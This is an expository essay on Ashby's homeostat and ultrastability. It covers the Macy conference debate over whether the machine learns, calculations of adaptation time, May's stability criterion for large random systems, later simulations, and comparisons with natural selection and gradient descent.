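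Ashby thought that an organism could conserve its adaptations if its parts learned separately. He took an example from G. H. Parker, who fed one side of a sea-anemone's mouth alternately with meat and with filter paper soaked in meat juice. The tentacles accepted both for about eight or ten trials, then took only the meat. When Parker moved to the other side, the tentacles there accepted the paper too, until they had also learned the difference. Separation protects what one part has learned from changes in the others, but here it also meant that the anemone had to learn the same distinction twice.

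Ashby kept working on the problem after *Design for a Brain* was published. In *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, Ashby (1956) studied how adaptations accumulate and the condition for zero "retroactive inhibition", the psychologists' name for the harm that new learning does to old. The volume's index records that he had proved that learning parts must be separated, and had proved it better than in the book.

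### One setting for two environments

A homeostat did not always lose its first adaptation when it made a second, and Ashby found a way to make it keep both. He put part of the machine under the control of a uniselector and occasionally reversed one commutator by hand, so that the machine alternated between two environments. The first reversal made the uniselector move to a position that happened to be stable in both environments, and later reversals caused no more switching. Ashby had predicted this, because a setting that suits only one environment is lost at the next reversal, so the uniselector keeps moving until it reaches a setting that suits both.

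The earlier two-variable example, which is stable if $ab < 0.36$, shows what such a setting is like. None of the switch's four values of $b$ is stable both when $a = 1$ and when $a = -1$, so if the environment kept alternating, the switch would have to find a new value after every reversal. If the switch also had a fifth value, $b = 0.3$, then $ab$ would be either $0.3$ or $-0.3$ at that value, and both are below 0.36. Each search would end at one of three stable values. If the draws were random, each search would have a one in three chance of ending at 0.3, and the switch would reach this lasting value at the third search on average.

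The value lasts because it makes the effect of $x_1$ on $x_2$ too weak to cause a runaway in either direction. The system still behaves differently in the two environments. When $a = -1$, the variables swing back and forth as they return to the centre. When $a = 1$, the slower part of the deviation decays at a rate of only about 0.05. In Ashby's tracing, too, the magnets' response to the same push differed slightly but distinctly with the position of the commutator.

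Ashby pointed out that animals also have to cope with more than one environment. A cat has to catch mice, which tend to run into corners, and birds, which tend to fly upwards, while a diving bird spends part of its time in air and part under water. One arrangement can sometimes suit two environments, as a snake's way of moving suits both undergrowth and water. But a homeostat that found such a setting was not remembering two solutions and choosing between them. If it needed $b = -1$ in one place and $b = 1$ in another, it would still have had to search for each again on every visit. Ashby did not think that settings suited to many environments explained how animals manage, because success still came all at once and such settings are so rare that a search for one would take too long.

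### The argument at the Macy conference

Ashby presented the homeostat to the ninth Macy conference in March 1952, in a talk called *Homeostasis*. The audience might have been expected to welcome the machine. It included Julian Bigelow, who had helped define purpose as feedback nine years earlier but was also Ashby's most persistent critic. Bigelow said the homeostat might be "a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what".

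In one dispute about the search, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson doubted that an ant looking for sugar on a table was doing anything comparable to a uniselector. Ashby replied that observers had often described random trying in difficult situations, in animals from the single-celled *Paramecium* upwards. When the physician Henry Quastler suggested that Ashby surely didn't think this was the only way for an organism to find a favourable condition, Ashby said he knew of no other. This was rash, since the cow in cold air, his own later example, warms itself without random trials. He was more careful when the engineer Jerome Wiesner called the machine "randomly operated", objecting that its behaviour depended determinately on whether its essential variables were inside their limits.

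Afterwards Ashby noted in his journal how strongly Bigelow had insisted that random searching had no advantage over systematic searching. The homeostat's search combined the two, since its uniselectors stepped through their positions in order but the values at those positions were random. Bigelow's point applies more to how a search could use its failures, and the homeostat made very little use of them.

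Bigelow also asked how the random discovery of an equilibrium was comparable to learning. "I don't think it matters," Ashby replied. "Your opinion is as good as mine." Bigelow said that an animal in a maze does something people call learning. He granted that the homeostat found a solution, but he did not see why that meant it had learned anything. Ashby answered that, leaving introspection aside, the word "learning" in its objective sense rests on observations of just this kind of thing.

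The zoologist J. Z. Young then said that the essence of learning is a change in a system's properties after it has been through a procedure, and he thought the homeostat showed no such change. Ashby asked whether an animal behaves differently after it has learned something. When Bigelow agreed that it does, Ashby replied, "Well, the homeostat behaves differently."

By Young's definition, Ashby was right that the homeostat learned if the observer watches only the magnets, because their response to a push changes. An observer who also watches the uniselectors finds a single unchanging field. But the same would be true of an animal if it were as determinate as Ashby supposed, so the unchanging field is no reason to say that the animal learns and the homeostat doesn't.

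Bigelow's reply was harder to answer. He said that if someone bangs on a box that has a ball bearing inside and a hole in the bottom, the ball will eventually fall through, and by Ashby's standard the box has learned. The logician Walter Pitts answered that the homeostat was "a bit better than that", which is true but needs an argument. The box behaves differently once the ball has gone, but the change doesn't compensate for anything, and the box cannot respond if someone blocks the hole and drills another. The homeostat's new setting compensated for a particular reversal, and the machine could search again after the next one. Ashby had left this out of his answer to Young. In his book, he had used the example of the damaged car to reject a change in behaviour alone as a test of learning. His definition there required the later behaviour to be better adapted, which also excludes the box.

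Pitts was willing to call the homeostat a learning device. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch then asked Bigelow whether he would say the same of the mechanical mouse built by the mathematician Claude Shannon, and Bigelow said he would. McCulloch argued that the homeostat was therefore a learning device in exactly the sense that the mouse learned to run one maze.

This argument depends largely on the words "one maze". Shannon's mouse explored by trial until it reached its target, and relays under the floor stored the direction in which it had last left each square. Put back at the start, it went straight to the target. The homeostat likewise met a repeated push with the response it had found and did not search again. The two differed when something changed. If someone moved a wall, the mouse had to explore again where the old directions failed, but it could still use what it had stored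 about other squares. In the homeostat, a new search could discard connections that had nothing wrong with them. Wiesner had said earlier in the discussion that the mouse came close to being a learning machine, and this difference is a good reason to rank it above the homeostat.

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson asked Hutchinson whether an ecological system shows roughly the same sort of learning as Ashby's machine. Hutchinson, who had doubted the comparison with an ant, said that it definitely does.

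## How long would a larger homeostat take to adapt?

In Ashby's demonstrations the homeostat found a stable setting within a few trials, but it had only four units and faced one change at a time. A brain is vastly larger and has to cope with many kinds of environment. Ashby called the time it would need to adapt the most serious difficulty facing his scheme. He calculated this time first for an animal that meets many environments, and then for a system with many variables.

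For the first calculation he supposed that each field has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and that its chances in different environments are independent. A field then suits two particular environments with probability one in a hundred, and $N$ of them with probability $1/10^N$. The average length of a search is proportional to the reciprocal of this probability. If one environment takes one second, a search for a single field that suits all $N$ takes

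$$t = \tfrac{1}{10}\cdot 10^{N} = 10^{N-1}\ \text{seconds}.$$

Adapting to three environments takes 100 seconds, which an animal might tolerate. Adapting to twenty takes about 3.2 billion centuries, more than twenty times the age of the universe. Faster components hardly help, because a machine that ran a million times faster could adapt to only six more environments in the same time.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Environments often resemble one another, so a field that suits one may well suit the next. Suppose that any field that suits the environments so far has an even chance of suiting the next one. Finding a field that suits all twenty then takes $2^{19}$ seconds, or about six days. But the time still doubles with every added environment, and a hundred of them would take some $2 \times 10^{20}$ centuries. Ashby's conclusion that brains do not use this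 method therefore holds even when his figures are made much more favorable to the method.

### All at once, in turn or separately

An animal's many environments can also count as one large environment, which adds variables to the system. Ashby asked whether a homeostat of a hundred units could adapt, and concluded that one with as many variables as a brain would have effectively no chance of adapting. Yet an infant is almost certain to acquire a full set of adult adaptations within twenty years, so either the whole theory was wrong or something was missing from it.

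To find out what was missing, he compared three ways in which $N$ main variables might become stable, giving each a probability $p$ of becoming stable in any one second. If all of them must become stable in the same second, the average wait is $1/p^N$. If each can start only after the previous one has settled, and settled variables stay settled, the average wait is $N/p$. If they all search at the same time without affecting one another, he put the wait at roughly $1/p$. His example had a thousand variables, with $p = 1/2$.

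| How the variables settle | Formula | Ashby's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | $1/p^N$ | $3 \times 10^{291}$ centuries | The same |
| One after another | $N/p$ | About 8 minutes | About 33 minutes |
| Independently | Roughly $1/p$ | About half a second | 2 seconds for an average variable, about 11 for the last |

Ashby made a slip in the second and third rows, halving where his formulas require doubling. The formula for the third row also gives the wait for an average variable, when the question was how long all thousand would take. The number still searching halves every second, so about one is left after ten seconds. The probability that all of them have settled by time $t$ is

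$$\left(1 - 2^{-t}\right)^{1000},$$

which is about 38 per cent at ten seconds and 97 per cent at fifteen. These corrections make no difference to the argument. Half an hour is a practical length of time, and a number of centuries with 292 digits is not.

Ashby also imagined someone watching the last digits of passing cars' number-plates and waiting for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. If ten consecutive cars must show the digits in order, the wait will average about ten billion cars. If the watcher can wait for a 0, then for a 1, and so on, with other cars passing in between, Ashby reckoned that about fifty cars would be enough. The average is 100, ten for each digit. Crystals form in the second way. Even the smallest visible crystal contains billions of molecules, which would never all fall into position at once, but they can join a growing crystal one at a time.

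The slow arrangement loses its partial successes. If 999 variables are stable and one is not, the next trial changes the conditions for all of them, as in a fully connected homeostat, where a new value in one unit affects every magnet. Ashby called a set of wholly separate ultrastable systems *iterated*. Unlike the homeostat, such a set would adapt gradually and keep its earlier successes.

### The chance that a random system is stable

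The formula $1/p^N$ assumes that each variable has its own chance of being stable, whatever the others are doing. Stability does not divide up so neatly. Ashby gave an example with three variables, whose effects on one another are the entries in this table:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -3 & -2 & 2\\ -6 & -5 & 6\\ -5 & 2 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row lists the effects on one variable, and the negative numbers on the diagonal mean that every variable opposes its own deviation. Holding any one variable at zero lets the other two return to rest. When all three are free, the system is unstable, and one combination of deviations grows at a rate of about 0.27. Testing each variable alone and each pair together would not have revealed this instability.

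Ashby therefore wanted to know how often a system assembled at random would be stable. A system of $n$ variables has $n$ rates of growth, like the two rates $\lambda$ in the earlier example, and it returns to rest only if every deviation dies away. Nobody had found a general formula for the probability, so he tested samples. He filled square tables with whole numbers between $-9$ and $9$ taken from Fisher and Yates's book, which he had also used for the uniselectors. He then used a rule by the mathematician Adolf Hurwitz to determine whether each system was stable without calculating its rates. The work grew roughly as $n^5$, so testing a system of six variables took about 32 times as long as testing one of three.

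Two variables need no sampling. The system is stable if

$$a_{11} + a_{22} < 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_{11}a_{22} > a_{12}a_{21}.$$

If the random numbers are as likely to be negative as positive, each condition holds about half the time. Reversing all four signs reverses the first condition but doesn't change the second, so both hold together about a quarter of the time. If both variables oppose their own deviations, the first condition always holds. The second, which is the test already used for two units of the homeostat, fails about one time in four, so the chance that both hold rises to about three quarters.

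Ashby thought his tests proved little, but they suggested to him that few large systems assembled at random would be stable. He recommended assuming that a large system is unstable until someone shows otherwise. He also warned that he had studied only linear systems and did not assume the nervous system was linear. Weintraub and Makridakis (1971), in *On the synthesis of general systems*, extended his work on linear systems and found that the probability of stability, $p$, falls exponentially as the number of variables grows. Since the average search takes $1/p$ trials, its length then rises exponentially.

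### How many connections a large system can have

In all these tests, almost every variable affected every other. Gardner (1968), working at the University of Illinois under Ashby's guidance, studied what happens when many of these connections are missing in *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems*. He made every variable oppose its own deviation, with a strength between 0.1 and 1, and drew the cross-effects from the range between $-1$ and 1. He then varied the proportion of cross-effects that were zero. His IBM 7094 computer took about 1.25 minutes to test one system of ten variables, and testing every possible system of that size would have taken more than $10^{94}$ years, so he too had to rely on samples.

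In small systems, the probability of stability rose smoothly as Gardner removed connections. By ten variables, the change was almost abrupt, with nearly all systems unstable when fewer than about 85 per cent of the connections were missing and nearly all stable when more were. He also recorded the proportion that had to be missing for three in four systems to be stable, from which we can calculate the number of connections that remained.

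| Variables | Possible connections | Missing when 75% are stable | Connections left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 12 | 58% | 5.0 |
| 6 | 30 | 74% | 7.8 |
| 8 | 56 | 80% | 11.2 |
| 10 | 90 | 83% | 15.3 |

The number of possible connections grows roughly as the square of the number of variables, but the number that a system can tolerate grows much more slowly. A system of ten variables can tolerate about one and a half connections per variable. Gardner was unsure how the trend would continue. The simplest curve through his results implied that a system of twenty variables could have fewer connections in total than a system of ten, which he found implausible. He thought it more likely that the proportion of possible connections that had to be missing would level off, perhaps at 90 per cent.

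Gardner and Ashby published results for systems of four, seven and ten variables in 1970. They called the proportion of connections present the *connectance*, and suggested that large systems would be stable up to a critical connectance and then suddenly become unstable. Two years later Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, derived the critical point for systems with many variables. In his version every variable returns to rest at a rate of 1 when left alone. Each possible connection exists with probability $C$, and the strengths of those that exist average zero, with a typical size $\alpha$ (strictly, the square root of the mean square). For large $n$, a system is almost certainly stable if

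$$\alpha\sqrt{nC} < 1$$

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1.

Roughly speaking, the square root arises because each variable receives about $nC$ effects from the others, with random signs. These effects partly cancel, so their total grows only as the square root of their number. The system becomes unstable when this total outweighs each variable's own tendency to return to rest. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, each variable can receive about four connections without the system becoming unstable, whether there are a hundred variables or a million. If every cell in a brain received 10,000 connections, their typical strength would have to be below a hundredth of the cell's damping for the system to be stable.

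May's rule also answers Gardner's question about larger systems. The missing proportion does approach 100 per cent, but slowly enough that the total number of connections still grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. Given Gardner's figure for ten variables, twenty could have a little over 30 of their 380 possible connections.

In a large homeostat, the sharpness of the change from stability to instability is as much of a problem as where it occurs. Almost every random setting is stable on one side of the critical point, so there is hardly anything to search for, while stable settings on the other side are so rare that the search will not end in any reasonable time. Drawing settings at random is useful only in a narrow band around the critical point, and this band shrinks as the system grows. A designer could avoid the problem by giving the switches mostly weak values, but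 then the parts would have little influence on one another, and an animal whose eyes barely affect its muscles will rarely catch prey.

May's result interested ecologists because many of them had supposed that more complicated communities would be more stable. He also gave an example that bears on Ashby's problem, using Gardner and Ashby's results to compare two ways of connecting twelve species. When 15 per cent of the possible connections existed and could link any of the species, practically none of the communities were stable, but 35 per cent were stable when the same number of connections fell within three separate groups of four species.

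### Parts that are only sometimes connected

Complete separation makes adaptation quick, but a creature made of wholly separate parts could never coordinate its eyes, legs and jaws to catch anything. Ashby therefore wanted something between complete separation and full connection, and he thought physiologists had already found it. Those who explained behaviour by reflexes pointed out that the pupil's response to light and the knee-jerk each happen the same way whether or not the other is happening. The Gestalt psychologists replied that what happens at one point in the nervous system depends on what is happening at others. Charles Sherrington had shown in 1906 that both could be right. In a dog whose spinal cord had been cut off from its brain, a weak tail reflex did not interfere with the stepping reflex, and two reflexes that did not interfere with each other when weak might do so when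 strong.

Learning can also mean making two activities independent. For a learner-driver who can only just keep a car in the middle of the road, every attempt to change gear may send it towards the pavement, whereas a skilled driver changes gear without affecting the steering.

Ashby needed a strict test of independence because physical contact doesn't show whether one part affects another. Two electrical parts may be bolted together with an insulator between them, while a radio receiver responds to a transmitter many miles away. His test was to run the system twice from starting states that differ only in the value of $B$. If $A$ behaves identically both times, $A$ is independent of $B$, at least from those states. A bacteriologist uses a similar test to see whether a chemical affects growth, putting equal numbers of microbes in two tubes that differ only in the chemical's concentration.

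By this test, two variables may be independent in some states and connected in others. Ashby used *part-functions*, his term for variables that stay constant for some periods and change during others. Suppose that $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$. While $B$ stays constant, changes in $A$ cannot affect $C$. When $B$ becomes active again, they can. A system with many such variables keeps dividing into small groups and joining up in new ways, even though its wiring stays the same. Ashby called a system of ultrastable parts joined in this way *multistable*. Each group can search for a stable setting while the rest of the system keeps its settings. Early in 1948, before the homeostat worked, he estimated that a system would find a stable set of values quickly only if no more than about six to ten part-functions were active at once, on average.

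How separate the parts must be depends on how far a search spreads. Suppose that a part that is searching upsets, on average, $m$ settled parts before it settles itself, and that each of these then has to search and may upset others. In a large system, a single disturbance leads on average to

$$1 + m + m^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

searches, provided that $m$ is less than 1. This gives two searches if $m$ is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If $m$ is more than 1, the disturbance is liable to spread through the system like an epidemic, and parts will lose their settings faster than they find them. Complete independence is therefore unnecessary, but a small increase in connection near $m = 1$ can turn a short search into an endless one. The calculation treats all parts alike, which a real nervous system would not do.

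Ashby's remedy also requires an environment that can be divided into independent parts, because each of his separate systems includes some variables from the animal and some from its surroundings. The driver can learn to steer and change gear independently because the gear lever does not steer the car. If everything in an environment affected everything else, dividing the brain would achieve little, because a change in one part would reach the others through the environment. Ashby accepted this. He observed that an ultrastable system adapts easily to an environment with a few independent variables and with difficulty to one with many linked variables, and that people find the same kinds of problems easy and hard, as intelligence tests show. He took this as further evidence that the ultrastable system resembles a brain, but the second kind of problem would be harder for almost any method.

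Ashby later built a larger machine on this plan, DAMS (Dispersive and Multistable System), but it never gave as clear a demonstration as the homeostat had. His case for multistability therefore rested on calculation, and other people used computers to run the useful experiments on larger or less connected homeostats.

### Homeostats in simulation

Ashby had speculated about a mobile homeostat that would look for bright places. Battle (2014), in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, simulated one that closely followed the original machine's design. The simulated robot took longer to reach equilibrium when it had more units, and less time when the units had fewer connections with one another. Both results agree with Ashby's argument, but their direction alone does not confirm the enormous numbers, because the robot would also take longer with more units if search time grew only in proportion to the number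 of units.

Battle did not use the best-connected design in the physical robot he went on to build, which circled a lamp. He removed both connections between its two units, so each could affect the other only by moving the robot and changing the light on its photocells. This was enough for the two motors to work together. The environment carried all of the interaction between the units, which shows on a small scale why separating the parts of a controller does not separate the joint system.

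The robot's random search had to find only four numbers, the effects of two light signals on two motors. Battle fixed each unit's effect on itself at $-0.7$, and he also fixed the effect of the warning signal that came on when the light was too dim. Because the light from a lamp falls off with the square of the distance, he processed the photocell readings to give the motors only the lamp's direction, and used the overall brightness separately as the essential variable. When the robot strayed too far, another routine brought it back to a set distance and direction from the lamp before it tried a new setting. Each of these measures either made the search simpler or limited the effect of a failed trial.

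An online simulation, also called *Ashby's Mobile Homeostat*, adapts Ashby's reversal experiments to a moving robot. A visitor waits until the robot has found a stable setting and then swaps its two eyes, so that light on the left produces the signal that light on the right used to produce. The robot may then have to search again. It sometimes gets stuck in a useless cycle, which is another case of the poor terminal field problem, here in a system with only two units. The instructions advise the visitor to reload the page when this happens.

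Stefano Franchi had already simulated the original homeostat and a mobile version with one degree of freedom. His *Homeostats for the 21st Century?* (2013) concludes that Ashby's claims about the machine's ability to adapt need to be "slightly weakened" but that the overall results stand. Franchi mainly wanted to recover Ashby's view that adaptation to the environment governs every aspect of life, which would make living things less autonomous than most philosophers have thought. *Interpreting Ashby*, a published reply, objects that readers might take the homeostat for Ashby's final position on homeostasis, or for an adequate model of the brain. Ashby's own calculations support the reply, since they rule out a brain that works like one large homeostat.

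### Random search in a network of 1,500 variables

These simulated machines were small, but Ashby's argument is about large ones. In *Exploratory Adaptation in Large Random Networks*, Schreier, Soen and Brenner (2016) tested random search in networks hundreds of times larger. They wanted to know how a single cell might cope with a hardship that none of its ancestors had met and for which it has no inherited response. Their model is effectively ultrastable, although they don't use the term.

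Each variable $x_i$, which one can think of as the activity of a gene, follows the equation

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_{j} W_{ij}\tanh(x_j) - x_i .$$

$W_{ij}$ is the effect of variable $j$ on variable $i$. $\tanh(x_j)$ is close to $x_j$ when $x_j$ is small but always stays between $-1$ and $1$, which limits how strongly one variable can affect another. Most possible connections are absent, and the pattern of those present stays fixed. A weighted sum of the variables, $y$, represents some overall property of the cell. The cell is in its "comfort zone" as long as $y$ stays within 3 units of a required value. Whenever $y$ is outside that zone, the strength of every existing connection drifts by small random steps. Inside the zone, the drift practically stops.

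The homeostat's uniselectors replaced a setting with an unrelated one, whereas these networks change their settings gradually, in small random steps that are as likely to make matters worse as better. Schreier and colleagues simulated 500 networks of each kind and counted how many had settled in the comfort zone after 2,000 units of time. With up to about 200 variables, a fair proportion settled, and the pattern of connections made little difference. With 1,500, hardly any settled if the connections were spread evenly.

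The exception was networks with *hubs*, a few variables that each affect a very large number of others, and about half of these networks settled. When Schreier and colleagues reversed the connections, so that a few variables received a very large number of them instead of sending them, only 3 per cent settled. Adding just eight outgoing hubs to evenly connected networks raised the proportion that settled from zero to about 40 per cent. Removing a network's leading hubs lowered the proportion considerably, while removing the same number of variables at random did not. Networks settled more often still when their hubs also reinforced their own activity. Cells contain a few master genes that regulate hundreds of others, and many of these master genes also regulate themselves.

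Schreier and colleagues suggest that hubs help because a change in a hub moves many variables together. In an evenly connected network, each variable has a small influence, and many small random changes are unlikely to add up to a movement of $y$ in one direction. The researchers also found that networks with outgoing hubs were more likely to come to rest by themselves when the connections were left fixed and no requirement was imposed. Part of the advantage is therefore that a random search in such a network has more resting states to find.

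May's rule would not have predicted these results. It depends on the rates of growth near a resting state at zero. Reversing the direction of every connection leaves these rates unchanged, but in the simulations it cut the proportion of successes from a half to one in thirty. The connections were also about ten times too strong for zero to be a stable resting state. The networks could still settle because $\tanh$ limits every effect, so deviations from zero stop growing and the network may come to rest elsewhere. Ashby's and May's calculations concern systems in which effects stay proportional to their causes, so they do not show that a large system with such limits is almost never stable.

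The timing of the search mattered here, as it had in the homeostat. Between 20 and 70 per cent of the networks settled across a range of drift speeds that varied by a factor of more than 100,000. Above a certain speed the proportion fell rapidly, because the connections changed before the variables had time to respond. The time to success also varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation slightly larger than the average.

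Schreier and colleagues tested how much of this was due to searching and how much to luck by moving the required value of $y$ away from zero, where the networks' ordinary fluctuations seldom took it. At a distance of about 20, $y$ was in the right range only 2 per cent of the time by chance, but about 20 per cent of the networks found a way to stay there. So the search did help, although about four in five networks failed within the time allowed.

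The networks had an easier task than Ashby's fully connected homeostat, which had to keep every magnet within its limits. The networks had to keep only one quantity within a fairly wide range, and a great many combinations of connections could do that. Schreier and colleagues call the task "modest", and when they narrowed the comfort zone, the proportion of networks that settled dropped sharply. Each of Ashby's twenty environments would add another requirement for the same connections to meet, and a cell or an animal with twenty essential variables would face a similar problem. Hubs make a large network more likely to find one acceptable state, but Ashby's first calculation was about finding a setting that meets many requirements at once.

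## How far does ultrastability resemble natural selection and training?

In the preface to *Design for a Brain*, Ashby described his work as, in a sense, a theory of the "natural selection" of behaviour-patterns. He argued that stable arrangements in a nervous system tend to replace unstable ones, which tend to destroy themselves, just as the successful in a species tend to replace the unsuccessful because the dead cannot breed. He expected both processes to lead to ever better adaptation, of inherited form in the species and of learned behaviour in the individual. He warned that this was only an "impressionist picture" of his theory.

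Natural selection depends on how well one form does relative to others. A poorly adapted animal may live a long and healthy life, but if it leaves fewer descendants than its neighbours, its form becomes rarer with each generation. The homeostat instead eliminated settings by a fixed test, which was whether they kept the magnets within 45 degrees.

Ashby later made the idea of selection much broader. In the summary of the 1960 edition, quoted in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, he claimed that every isolated system that obeys fixed laws is selective, because it moves towards states of equilibrium that resist further change. Forms that reproduce are then a special case, since they resist destruction by producing more of themselves. The page calls this an overstatement. Some systems that conserve energy never settle and can move through nearly all the states open to them.

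### What the homeostat lacked

A species tries many variants at once. Suppose that one variant in a hundred can cope with some new hardship. If a hundred animals each try one, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

A single homeostat facing the same odds has to make its trials one after another, and needs a hundred on average. It also has to survive every failure, whereas a species can lose ninety-nine animals and continue through the hundredth. *How to walk on ridges*, a paper on computer search, points out that nature can waste individuals, but that every step is valuable to a practical algorithm. It proposes a short-term memory as a substitute for a large population, but the homeostat had neither.

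Gabora (2013) raised a related objection to Darwinian accounts of creativity, arguing that an artist's successive sketches are not a generation from which the artist selects, because making one sketch changes the standard for judging the next. The homeostat's trials were also successive, but its standard, the 45-degree limit, stayed the same, and only the starting state changed from trial to trial.

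Successful animals also breed, and their offspring inherit nearly everything that worked, along with a few changes. This is how an eye can improve over thousands of generations. In the homeostat, the setting tried after a narrow failure was no more likely to work than one tried after a hopeless failure. Ashby's claim about ever better adaptation, however, referred to systems with part-functions, whose settled parts can keep their settings while others search. Such a system can accumulate successes, but it does not copy them.

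Computer programs can be closer to evolution in this respect. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) contrasts ordinary software, which people can copy between machines, with an organism's knowledge, which is lost when its body fails. An engineer can make several copies of a partly trained neural network and train each one further, but nothing in the homeostat corresponded to this.

### Can a machine outdo its designer?

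Ashby used the idea of selection to answer the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than its designer. According to the introduction to a reprint of *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956), his 1952 article "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" answered yes, if the machine can use information from its own experience. Its design then comes from both the person who built it and the environment that supplied the information. The introduction links the question to the argument from design for the existence of God, which assumes that no machine can contain more design than its maker put in.

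In the 1956 paper, Ashby treats all problem-solving as selection. He argued that producing possible answers is easy, and that a child may doodle the equation $\cos^2 x + \sin^2 x = 1$ by accident. The equation takes 73 binary symbols in a simple code. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of colliding molecules are read as binary symbols, a cubic centimetre of air produces the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. But it produces false equations just as readily. A child who learns mathematics becomes more selective and writes fewer equations, because the child stops writing false ones.

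A person can also select something indirectly. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve separates the stones from the soil. Ashby measured the two stages in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equal possibilities. Someone who knows two plumbers and decides to ring Green has made a one-bit choice. The secretary who looks up Green's number has to pick it out from 50,000 others, which is a choice of

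$$\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6 \text{ bits}.$$

Similarly, Ashby required the homeostat's four needles to be stable at the centre and left the machine to select among its combinations, whose number he rounded here to 300,000. He had not foreseen which ones it would keep. A critic might still object that he had supplied all the variety himself through the table of random numbers, but Ashby replied that a designer could use a noisy vacuum tube instead. He claimed "the closest formal similarity" between Darwinian selection and the way such a machine arrives at a solution.

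The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much selection the machine adds. If a proportion $p$ of the settings are acceptable, finding one contributes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of selection. When half the settings work, the machine contributes one bit, the same as the person choosing between two plumbers. When one in a hundred works, it contributes about 6.6 bits. The search takes $1/p$ trials on average, so each additional bit doubles its expected length. A homeostat could therefore select far more than its designer only through a very long search.

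Ashby recognised the problem and looked for ways round it, but his chess example exaggerates it. He imagined ten men on each side, each able to move to six squares, and multiplied the possibilities as if all ten men moved at every turn. Two moves by each player then gave $6^{40}$ combinations, which would take nearly a billion billion years to examine at a million a second. But a chess player moves one man at a time, so there are about 60 possible moves at each turn and $60^4$ combinations, or about 13 million, which would take 13 seconds to examine at the same rate. Looking further ahead is still impractical, since examining ten moves by each player would take about $10^{22}$ years.

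At the other extreme, Ashby pointed out that a search can be very short if every signal rules out half the remaining possibilities. Nineteen such signals would identify one of the homeostat's 390,625 combinations. The machine's signal, that a magnet had gone too far, was evidence against only the current setting.

### Blind variation and selective retention

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell named the general pattern "blind variation and selective retention". *Universal Selection Theory* quotes his claim that such a process is fundamental to all genuine increases in knowledge. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Blind Variation and Selective Retention* adds a third principle that is only implicit in Campbell's phrase, an asymmetry that lets a system pass into a stable configuration. The homeostat's uniselectors supplied the variation and retention, and its relays supplied the asymmetry.

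In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell (2003) use gravel on a road to illustrate an absorbing condition, one that a thing can enter but not leave. Passing tyres knock the stones about with no bias towards the edges, but the gravel ends up there because the tyres do not disturb it once it has arrived. If a thing has any chance of entering an absorbing condition, and there is no other to get stuck in, it will eventually enter it. Ashby's terminal field is also an absorbing condition, as long as nothing disturbs the system afterwards.

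Bickhard and Campbell hold that selection is a general way of explaining why one thing fits another, and that biological evolution is only one case of it. A process can therefore count as selection even if it has no counterpart to genes. This is a reasonable defence of Ashby's use of the word, but it is limited because gravel and homeostats fit the description as well as species do, and only species build up anything as elaborate as an eye.

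*Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (Kronfeldner, 2009) separates three meanings of "blind" variation. Variation is *random* if every variant is equally likely, *undirected* if whatever makes a variant useful has no influence on whether it arises, and *unjustified* if nobody knows in advance whether it will work. Biologists call mutation blind in the sense of undirected, although some mutations are much more common than others. Ashby's analogy holds well on blindness, because the homeostat's variation was also undirected, though not random while it ran. Each uniselector's next position was the same whichever way the magnets had gone.

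### One weight, then ten

Training a neural network means adjusting its *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. The usual method is *gradient descent*, which calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. An example with a single weight shows how this differs from the homeostat's search.

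Suppose a weight $w$ can lie anywhere between $-10$ and $10$ and must come within 0.1 of 3. The acceptable range is 0.2 wide and the whole range is 20 wide, so a random draw succeeds one time in a hundred. An ultrastable system that draws new values at random needs 100 trials on average.

Gradient descent needs a measure of error, such as $(w-3)^2$. The slope of this error is $2(w-3)$. With a step size of 0.25, each step changes the weight to

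$$w - 0.25 \times 2(w-3) = w - 0.5(w-3),$$

which halves its distance from 3. Starting at $-10$, the weight moves to $-3.5$, then to $-0.25$, then to about 1.4. After seven steps it is at 2.898, just outside the range, and the eighth step takes it to 2.949.

Now suppose there are ten such weights and all must be right at once. A random draw gets all ten right with probability $(1/100)^{10}$, so the search takes $10^{20}$ trials on average. At the homeostat's pace of about 2.5 seconds a trial, that is about eight trillion years. Gradient descent on the sum of the ten squared errors still needs eight steps, because each step halves all ten distances.

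Two other methods lie between these extremes. If the system can test each weight separately, it finds all ten in about 1,000 trials. Ashby had calculated this advantage of separate parts for large systems. The system can also imitate evolution in a simple way. It cycles through the ten weights, moves one at a time up or down by 0.2 at random, and keeps the change only if the total error falls. A weight that starts at $-10$ needs 65 upward moves, and half the attempts are in the wrong direction.

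| Method | What each trial reveals | Trials for one weight | Trials for ten weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw all the weights again | Whether all are within range | 100 | $10^{20}$ |
| Draw each weight separately | Whether that weight is within range | 100 | 1,000 |
| Make small random changes and keep improvements | Whether the total error fell | 130 | About 1,500 |
| Gradient descent | The slope of the error for every weight | 8 | 8 |

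With one weight, the evolutionary method is slower than drawing at random. It does far better with ten because it keeps earlier improvements. It also needs more detailed feedback than the homeostat had. If the feedback showed only whether all ten weights were right, there would be no basis for choosing which small changes to keep.

The last two methods depend on continuity, meaning that a small change in a weight makes only a small change in the error. Ashby thought that evolution would have been far slower if continuity had been less common, and he noted that stock-breeders make faster progress when an animal's characteristics vary continuously with its genes. Chess is difficult partly because moving a rook by one square may completely change the value of a position. But the homeostat made no use of continuity, because neighbouring positions on a uniselector held unrelated values.

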